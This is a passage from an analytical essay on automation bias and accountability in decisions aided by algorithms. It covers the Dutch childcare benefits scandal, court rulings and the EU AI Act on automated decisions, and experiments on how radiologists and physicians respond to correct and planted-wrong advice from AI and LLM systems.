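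The family's nationality may have been part of the reason. Until October 2018, the model gave applicants a higher score if they did not have Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority ruled was discriminatory. A reviewer who would have objected to this could not know that it had affected the case in front of him.

Parents often couldn't get even the partial answer officials had. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing often got no reply. The authority could demand large sums back at once over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The state secretary conceded that applying the law strictly had often led to large repayment demands for small errors. The office also wrongly cut benefits when it failed to register papers that parents had sent.

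Such mistakes could have affected the model's later scores. According to the state secretary's letter, developers gave the model new examples of correct and incorrect claims, using claims that officials had reviewed. If the office lost a family's papers and an official marked the claim as incorrect, the model could learn to give similar families a higher score. The developers also added some randomly chosen claims, which would have limited the effect but not removed it.

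The best available evidence suggests that the model did not make officials harsh. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office compared how its staff had handled claims picked by the model and claims picked by other means. For childcare, the comparison group was claims selected for their high amounts.

| What happened to the sampled childcare claims | Picked by the model | Picked for high amounts |
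|---|---|---|
| Official asked the parent for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Parent did not reply, or not fully | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |

When parents didn't respond, officials either sent a reminder or went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. They sent reminders to about a third of the unresponsive parents the model had selected, but to only 7% of those in the comparison group. The office found no sign that officials treated parents selected by the model more harshly. Its own staff coded the files, though two outside professors checked the method and results. Nobody judged whether the individual decisions were right. The sample was deliberately balanced across different outcomes, so these proportions don't describe all claims.

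The harshness therefore seems to have come from the law and the office's habits, but the model influenced who was exposed to it. According to the state secretary's letter, people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the highest scores. Treating people even-handedly after selection doesn't make up for that, just as searching drivers fairly doesn't make up for stopping only foreign ones.

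Appeals did little to expose the problem. The model picked almost 93,000 childcare and rent benefit claims, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Claimants filed 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, or about one objection for every sixteen reductions. Many of the reductions may have been correct, but a parent who doesn't know what she did wrong or why her claim was picked has little to put in an objection.

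For most of the decade, blame fell on the parents, although Elish's argument might lead one to expect it to fall on the reviewing officials. The parents had even less control over the system than the officials did. Blame eventually reached the cabinet. The government's attempt to correct the harm has been clumsy. It promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, and Amnesty International criticised the fixed amount for ignoring individual circumstances. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported that, according to a newspaper investigation, at least 20,000 recipients had not really been victims.

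The risk model was also only one of the ways people became caught up in the scandal. It selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the state has recognised about 5,500 as victims. Investigators of organised fraud searched the benefits records by nationality without using a risk model. In one case, a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

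### Where the law separates advice from decision

Courts have had to decide how much a person can rely on a score before the decision is no longer their own. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores indicating a high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores, because the maker of COMPAS treated their calculation as a trade secret.

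The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may consider a score, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report must warn them about the tool's weaknesses, including its secrecy. In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it.

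This rule protects the first part of answerability, at least formally, but it is easy to satisfy because almost any defendant's record contains something that would support a long sentence. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which may well be true, but neither he nor Loomis could check.

The EU's Court of Justice considered how lenders use credit scores in practice in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman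 would be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

The reasoning closely fits the displacement view, since a person can keep formal authority while the real decision is made earlier. It doesn't settle how much reliance on a score is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A benefits office whose staff reject six or seven in ten flagged claims after checking documents is a less clear case. Bail scores fall outside the ruling because separate EU rules govern data in criminal proceedings.

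In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Such an explanation would have been useful to the Dutch parents, although the right applies only to automated decisions.

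The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't depend on that condition. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people when a high-risk system assists in decisions about them for any of a list of sensitive uses, including public benefits and helping judges apply the law. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which people can use if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them that they consider harmful.

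A Dutch reviewer who saw neither the score nor the indicators could hardly have exercised the oversight that Article 14 describes. But the woman with the mammogram would gain less than a benefits claimant, because the duty to notify her and the right to an explanation don't apply to most diagnostic software. Such software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list of sensitive uses.

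Much of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so claimants may get little from it until those rules apply.

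### The Quebec courts' guidelines

In September 2026 the four levels of court in Quebec announced joint guidelines for judges who use generative AI. In the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the chief judges call them recommendations, though news reports described them as restrictions and their wording is firm. Judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the reasons. If using the tool would in effect do any of these things, the judge must not use it.

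The chief judges allow some secondary uses, provided the judge checks everything against the source. She may use a tool to find information in a particular document, summarise testimony in purely descriptive terms, or arrange facts she has already identified into a timeline. She may also use it to correct the language of texts she has written, but not of draft judgments.

The chief judges allow a tool to help report what someone said, and in what order, in a way that the judge can verify, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. By this standard, Rodriguez could not ask for statements that appear discriminatory, and he could not have software draft a ruling even after deciding the case. His timelines would be acceptable only if he had picked out the events first, which would use up much of the hour they save. But even a descriptive summary has to leave things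 out, and deciding what to leave out takes some judgment about relevance. The chief judges respond to this problem by telling judges to abstain when in doubt.

Quebec's policy does not allow judges to attribute any error to the tool. The two American federal judges explained false quotations by pointing to an intern's or clerk's use of AI, but a judge in Quebec could not offer that explanation as an excuse. Elish might call this a crumple zone written into policy. It is fairer than the radiologist's because Quebec's judges have no official AI tool that anyone expects them to use, and a judge who doesn't want to answer for a chatbot can choose not to use one.

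In an optional checklist at the end of the guidelines, the judge answers whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Working in this order is sequential use, and the record would be better evidence than the Wisconsin judge's assurance that he would have decided the same way. She also answers whether her use of AI would damage public confidence if disclosed, though the guidelines do not require her to disclose it.

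### Whether to tell the affected person

Lee objects to that omission. A losing litigant gets the judge's reasons but can't tell how the judge produced them, unless a citation turns out to be false. The litigant's lawyer therefore has to check every reference in every judgment, when the court could have said in one line which ones needed checking.

In a 2024 paper, Hatherley reaches the opposite conclusion for medicine. He rejects four arguments that doctors must tell patients when they use machine learning: that machine learning exposes patients to risks, that patients have a right to refuse it, that a reasonable patient would consider its use important, and that patients need to know about it to make choices in line with their own values. His replies draw partly on Cohen's list of undisclosed influences on a doctor and on the hidden values in textbooks. He adds that a duty to disclose could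 harm patients, because hospitals and developers might treat the disclosure as a warning the patient had accepted and use it to avoid responsibility for badly made or badly used software.

That danger is real, since consent forms already serve partly to protect hospitals. But it is a reason to stop disclosure from shifting liability, which lawmakers could do while still requiring disclosure. A rule like Quebec's, under which nobody may blame the tool, is compatible with telling people about it.

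Hatherley is more persuasive about routine cases. When a radiologist has studied the images and would defend the report herself, telling the patient that software was involved gives her little information she can use. If most doctors use AI for something, patients will soon stop reading general notices about it. Disclosure could also lower a patient's trust in a report that the software made more accurate, though experiments are needed to show how people actually react.

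His case is weaker when the patient could act on the information. A woman who wants a second opinion has good reason to ask whether the second radiologist uses the same program, because if both simply adopt its output, she has paid for the same opinion twice. She can't ask if nobody has told her about the program. A patient who came for her doctor's own opinion also has good reason to ask about the program if the doctor would follow it whenever they disagreed, and she too can't ask unless she knows it exists.

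Defendants have a stronger claim than patients. They can't go to another judge, the decision may cost them their liberty, and a fair hearing includes the chance to answer the evidence. Judges don't show the parties their clerks' memos, and a court could reasonably treat a machine's summary of the filings the same way. But a risk score is a claim about the defendant that he may be able to rebut, so he needs more than a notice that the court uses AI. If the court tells his lawyer that his score of four counts last year's missed hearing, she can bring the hospital records that explain his absence.

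## What automation bias is and how it is measured

The hospital records will help the man only if the judge is willing to consider evidence beyond his score of four. Automation bias makes that less likely. In *Automation bias*, a study of pilots first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works because the machine is usually right.

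When the machine is wrong, the shortcut can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the decision-maker follows wrong advice without checking other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. For example, the program marks harmless specks as suspicious, and the radiologist orders a biopsy she would otherwise have thought unnecessary. In an omission error, the decision-maker fails to act because the machine didn't alert them, as when the radiologist overlooks a small tumour that the program didn't mark. A judge who asks a tool to find discriminatory remarks, and never reads the one it missed, also makes an omission error.

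These categories suit a cockpit, where an alarm either sounds or stays silent. They fit less well when a program always displays something. If it labels a cancer "probably benign" and the radiologist agrees, her mistake resembles a commission error because she followed wrong advice, and an omission error because the cancer goes untreated. Goddard, in a doctoral thesis on prescribing software, counts following a false reassurance as an omission error.

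### From cockpits to clinics

Airlines and aviation authorities automated cockpits largely to prevent human error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka argues that automated aids also created opportunities for new errors. For example, a pilot who once scanned every gauge may start waiting for an alarm to signal a problem.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of such experiments, concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training cannot prevent it. Training may still reduce it. In one of Skitka's experiments, students she had warned about both kinds of error made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The warning had no measurable effect on omission errors.

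Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) extended the subject to healthcare in *Automation bias*, a review of several fields. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, they examined 74 papers and found the effect "fairly robust and generic" across fields, but evidence from public administration has appeared only recently.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. Many researchers had thought of it as a problem for people doing several things at once, like pilots. A radiologist checking a "probably benign" result, for example, has to read the images again, whereas a pilot can check an alarm by glancing at a gauge.

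### Deference, complacency and anchoring

A decision-maker who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily careless. The doctor whose program was more accurate than her own judgment did better by always following it than by always overriding it, although she repeated all its mistakes. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) call such a rational response "normative reliance". They studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. A radiologist who has learned that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer may sensibly spend less time on them, and will then miss some of the cancers the program missed.

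To tell bias from justified deference, we need to know what else the decision-maker could have checked, and how much time and effort that would have taken. Skitka made this easy by telling her students that the monitoring aid could fail but the gauges were always accurate, so they had no good reason to believe the aid when it conflicted with a gauge. It is harder to judge with a radiologist, who has no instrument that is always right and may have fifty more women's images to read.

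Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because one is satisfied that it works. Some researchers separate it from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Parasuraman and Manzey see the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, but acknowledge the disagreement.

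Alberdi and colleagues object that attributing errors to "complacency" blames the operator and often misidentifies the cause. A program that marks many harmless spots leaves a radiologist less time for the rest of the image. She may also dismiss a correct mark because it sits among obviously false ones, and so miss a cancer. Neither problem requires complacency, and the team found that software could mislead even image readers who said they distrusted it.

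People also give weight to first opinions from other people, a point Los Angeles's district attorney made about law clerks' proposed rulings. To show that people defer more to machines, researchers have to compare a machine's advice with the same kind of advice from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this in three studies, described in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, by attributing numeric predictions about teachers to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. If that holds generally, it supports the intermediary view's claim that a machine is one source among many, but not the further claim that the final judgment stays with the decision-maker, who may defer too much to both machines and people.

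The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice, which Goddard's thesis calls an error of dismissal. Romeo and Conti discuss a related tendency, algorithm aversion, which is an unwarranted reluctance to use a machine's advice. Clinicians routinely switch off or ignore alarms, sometimes because the alarms interrupt their work. A woman whose radiologist dismisses a correct warning is no better off than one whose radiologist accepts a false reassurance, so simply urging radiologists to distrust the program could protect some women at the expense of others.

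### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct way to study automation bias is to mix wrong advice with correct advice and count how often people follow the wrong advice. In Skitka's main experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to respond, and the other half faced the same events without one. Across the 100 events, the aid failed to prompt a needed response six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

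An unaided group is important because people make mistakes on their own. If half of doctors get a case wrong after bad advice, but a fifth would have got it wrong anyway, the advice accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage points. Lyell and Coiera complain that few studies reported whether errors were significantly more common than in a control condition. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) included this comparison in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which 120 medical students prescribed for nine invented patients, with correct, incorrect or no support from the software.

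Researchers can also ask people for an answer, show them automated advice and let them revise. Goddard did this with 26 British general practitioners, who each prescribed for 20 invented patients and then saw advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, or about 17% of the cases in which the advice was wrong. If their first answers were as accurate in those cases as in the rest, they switched in about a third of the cases in which the advice was wrong and their first answer was right. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of automation bias just because they divide by different numbers.

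This design shows whose mind the advice changed, but everyone has to form a view before seeing it. The result therefore applies to sequential use. It may understate the effect of advice shown alongside the case, which can also change how carefully a doctor examines the case.

None of these experiments fully reproduces real conditions. Researchers need enough wrong advice to measure its effect, but participants who see the software fail three times in ten may become warier than users of a program that fails three times in a hundred. Also, no one is harmed if a student prescribes the wrong drug to an invented patient. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses about harm rather than a demonstration of it.

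### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

In field studies, researchers often have only a record of what the machine recommended and what the person decided. From that record alone, they can't tell how much the recommendation influenced the decision. Suppose two judges each agree with a risk score's recommendation in 90% of cases. Without the score, one would have made almost all the same rulings, and the other would have ruled differently in a third of them.

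A high agreement rate doesn't prove automation bias, because competent sources often agree without influencing each other. The doctor and her program agreed on most patients although they worked independently. Dutch officials may have cut benefits in most of the claims the risk model picked because those claims contained real errors, not because the model had picked them. A low agreement rate doesn't prove good judgment either, because the decision-maker may be overriding the machine when it is right.

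*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) proposes a subtler measure. It defines the human's share of responsibility as *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *X* is the person's choice, *Y* is the system's output and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the proportion of our uncertainty about the choice that remains once we know the output. Suppose a judge detains half of all defendants, the software recommends detention for half, and the two agree in 90% of cases, whether the software recommends detention or release. Then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is about 0.47 bits, and the judge's share is about 47%. If they always agree, her share is zero.

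But it would also be zero if she had decided every case without seeing the recommendation and reached the same result each time. The ratio measures what she adds to the software's output, not how far the output changed her mind. Douer and Meyer also show that when a system is much better than its user, the user's share will be small even if she uses it optimally, so a low share can reflect justified deference.

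To detect a machine's influence on real decisions, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A court could withhold the score in randomly chosen cases. If it won't, researchers can compare defendants just above and just below the cutoff for recommending detention. These defendants are nearly alike, so if judges detain far more of those above the cutoff, the recommendation probably influenced them.

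### When imperfect advice helps

A program that is right 90% of the time doesn't make its user right 90% of the time. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *R* the decision-maker's accuracy when it is right, and *W* her accuracy when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy with the program is

*A* = *m* × *R* + (1 − *m*) × *W*.

If she ignores the program and its errors don't fall on unusually hard or easy cases, *R* and *W* both equal *U*, her accuracy without it. If she always follows it on a yes-or-no question, *R* is 100%, *W* is zero and *A* equals *m*. Automation bias lowers *W*, and dismissing good advice lowers *R*.

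The program improves her decisions overall if *A* is greater than *U*. To find the break-even point, set *A* equal to *U*, which gives *m* × (*R* − *W*) = *U* − *W*, and divide:

*m*\* = (*U* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

Suppose a radiologist is right in 80% of cases alone, 92% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Then *m*\* is 30/42, or about 71%. A program that is right less often than that makes her worse overall. If it is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 80% to 87.8%, but the gain is uneven:

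| Group, out of 1,000 people | Right decisions without the program | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 whose case drew right advice | 720 | 828 |
| 100 whose case drew wrong advice | 80 | 50 |
| Everyone | 800 | 878 |

The figures above are invented, but Skitka's experiment produced the same pattern. The aid in her experiment was right in 88 of 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to about 94% of those events but only 47% of the other 12. Their overall accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for students without the aid.

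The formula can overstate the effect of wrong advice, because programs tend to fail on hard cases, which people also find hard. If the radiologist would have been right without the program about only 55 of the 100 people in the second row, wrong advice reduced the number of correct decisions in that group by five, not thirty. Researchers therefore have to compare aided and unaided decisions on the same cases, as Skitka did.

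*W* can also change as the program improves. Romeo and Conti report that greater accuracy can increase users' trust and make them check less. Suppose the program becomes right 95% of the time, and *W* falls to 30% because the radiologist checks less. Overall accuracy still rises to 88.9%. The program gives wrong advice about fewer patients, but the radiologist is more likely than before to get each of those cases wrong.

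### What the average hides from the affected person

The woman with the mammogram has reason to welcome the program before her scan, because it raises her chance of a correct report from 80% to 87.8%. Once the program has given its advice, her chance is 92% if the advice is right and 50% if it is wrong. She can't know which, and the radiologist can't tell her, because a radiologist who knew the advice was wrong wouldn't follow it.

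Alberdi and colleagues warn that a program may cause "a transfer of risk from certain patients to others", such as those of a particular age or ethnic group. If the program's errors fall at random, every woman can expect it to improve her chances of a correct reading. But suppose the program is right only 65% of the time for women with dense breasts. If the radiologist's other figures are unchanged, the radiologist's accuracy for these women falls to 77.3%, and they would do better without the program even though it helps patients on average. A woman who knew this could ask for an unaided reading.

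Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the radiologist is still exercising her own judgment. If she adopted every output without opening the images, she would be right 90% of the time, compared with 87.8% when she looks at them. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy might prefer that she stop looking. But a patient who trusts her to catch the program's mistakes depends on *W*, which would fall from 50% to zero if she did.

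## How doctors respond to machine advice, right and wrong

Experiments suggest that many doctors fail to catch a program's mistakes, and that experience helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a standard category, such as "probably benign". Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

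| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were the best at resisting wrong AI suggestions. They still put more than half of the mammograms for which the AI was wrong in the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too alarming, which in a clinic would mean extra scans and biopsies for healthy women.

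The radiologists also chose the wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right, so they weren't just copying the program. If the rates in the table held across the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly, compared with the 70% they would have reached by copying every suggestion. They followed too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many right ones, as we would expect of people who can't easily tell them apart.

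All the readings in this experiment were aided, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own. Some of their errors may also have been minor, such as choosing a neighbouring category. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of mammography systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

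Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that machines are more misleading than people. This agrees with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding about predictions of teachers' performance.

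### Cancers the program doesn't mark

A program can also mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme. They examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without a program that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the program missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the program and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also fixed their gaze less often, and for less time, when the program had missed something.

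Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers maintained good specificity, meaning they rarely mistook a harmless spot for cancer because the program had marked it. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at that spot, but to check an unmarked image she has to search all of it, which is the work she might hope the program had saved her.

Taib's team tested only ten readers, on a set of images where the program made far more errors than usual. Still, the readers apparently took the absence of marks as reassurance, even though the marks only pointed to places in the image. This casts doubt on the idea that descriptive support is safe because it leaves the conclusion to the doctor.

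Software can also help by directing radiologists' attention. RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. If a program usually marks the right places, looking there first is a good habit, but it fails when a woman's cancer is somewhere else.

Experience seems to protect doctors more reliably against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst, and the program sometimes marked harmless quirks of anatomy as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers have seen hundreds of harmless variants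 and can recognise one even when a program has marked it. They called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

An obvious remedy is to teach doctors that programs make mistakes. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure automation bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan using an LLM. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

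*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in 2026, reports the results. Three doctors marked the reasoning behind each diagnosis without knowing which group the answer came from. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

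These averages probably understate how much the errors affected the doctors who saw them. Half the recommendations in the second group were sound, so if the whole loss came from the other three cases, it was about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although it was available to all of them.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that the doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course prevented many errors, much as Skitka's warnings reduced her students' commission errors.

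In 2026 the same team tested a more specific warning. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

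This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on doctors in a randomised trial, and it seems to work. But the doctors in the warning group got both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, so we can't tell which helped. The light may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. ChatGPT did not make the planted errors, so another model has a good chance of flagging them. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the other three may rate a real ChatGPT error as correct, and the doctor would then see a reassuring colour next to bad advice.

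### Doctors who get too little from good advice

Some doctors have the opposite problem and make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a doctor, its median score was 92%.

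The doctors would have scored much higher if they had adopted GPT-4's best answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't measure this. They may also have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors had used the program less than once a month, if at all.

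The scoring may explain part of the gap. Doctors earned points for naming up to three possible diagnoses, listing the evidence for and against each, and proposing further tests, and got nothing for a box they left empty. A program that fills every box in seconds has an advantage over a doctor with ten minutes per case, even if both would treat the patient the same way. So the trial is weaker evidence of misplaced distrust than the headline figures suggest. GPT-4 was also a 2023 model, and newer ones are considerably better, so ignoring their advice could now do more harm.

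Some doctors conclude from results like Goh's that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. Medical Economics reports that an essay in the medical journal JAMA makes this argument. It is a stronger version of Hatherley's third step, since it implies that doctors would help most by not taking part. But in Goh's study, GPT-4 worked from notes written by someone who had already interviewed and examined the patients and picked out what mattered.

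In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to collect the information themselves. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients voiced by an LLM. In randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. The assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

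The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the team could check how often unaided doctors made the same mistakes. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, unaided doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, and doctors who saw the suggestion did so 55.8% of the time. More than two-thirds of the mistakes shared by doctors who saw the suggestion might therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference suggests that the assistant misled some doctors, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

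At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because the doctors working without it couldn't look anything up. A family doctor who normally searches a medical website during difficult consultations would probably gain less from it.

### Experience, explanations and time

Qazi's and Goh's contrasting results suggest that the circumstances in which doctors get advice matter as much as the advice itself. Experience is the factor researchers have studied most, and it usually helps. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested a program that highlights behaviour relevant to autism in a child's medical notes, links it to the official diagnostic criteria and suggests whether the child is autistic. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had finished their medical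 training, each judged four real cases, two with the program and two without.

When the program's suggestion was wrong, the trainees never reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time. This difference rests on very few cases, since the percentages imply that the trainees faced a wrong suggestion only four times and the trained clinicians six times. The trained clinicians also did better with wrong suggestions than with right ones (56%), probably because the cases differed in difficulty. Participants were highly confident whether or not the program was right, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which decisions needed checking.

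Explanations could help doctors notice bad advice, but their format matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

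| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) |
| A list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 |

The step-by-step format helped most, but partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the benefit was no longer significant. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, so it can't establish whether the format helps beyond making GPT-4 more accurate.

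When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. This is the more surprising result, because doctors are taught to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon, and a list might be expected to help. Perhaps a list looks as though someone has already weighed the alternatives. Radiologists also agreed with GPT-4 about as often when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct, which suggests that they weren't using the explanations to check the diagnosis.

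Visual explanations may work better than written ones. The website Human-AI Coevolution summarises a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI that highlighted the parts of the image behind its output. When the AI's output was deliberately wrong and came with no explanation, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases. Highlighting roughly halved that rate. A radiologist can see at once that a program has based its result on a fold of skin, whereas she has to reason through a written explanation. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the study included only six radiologists.

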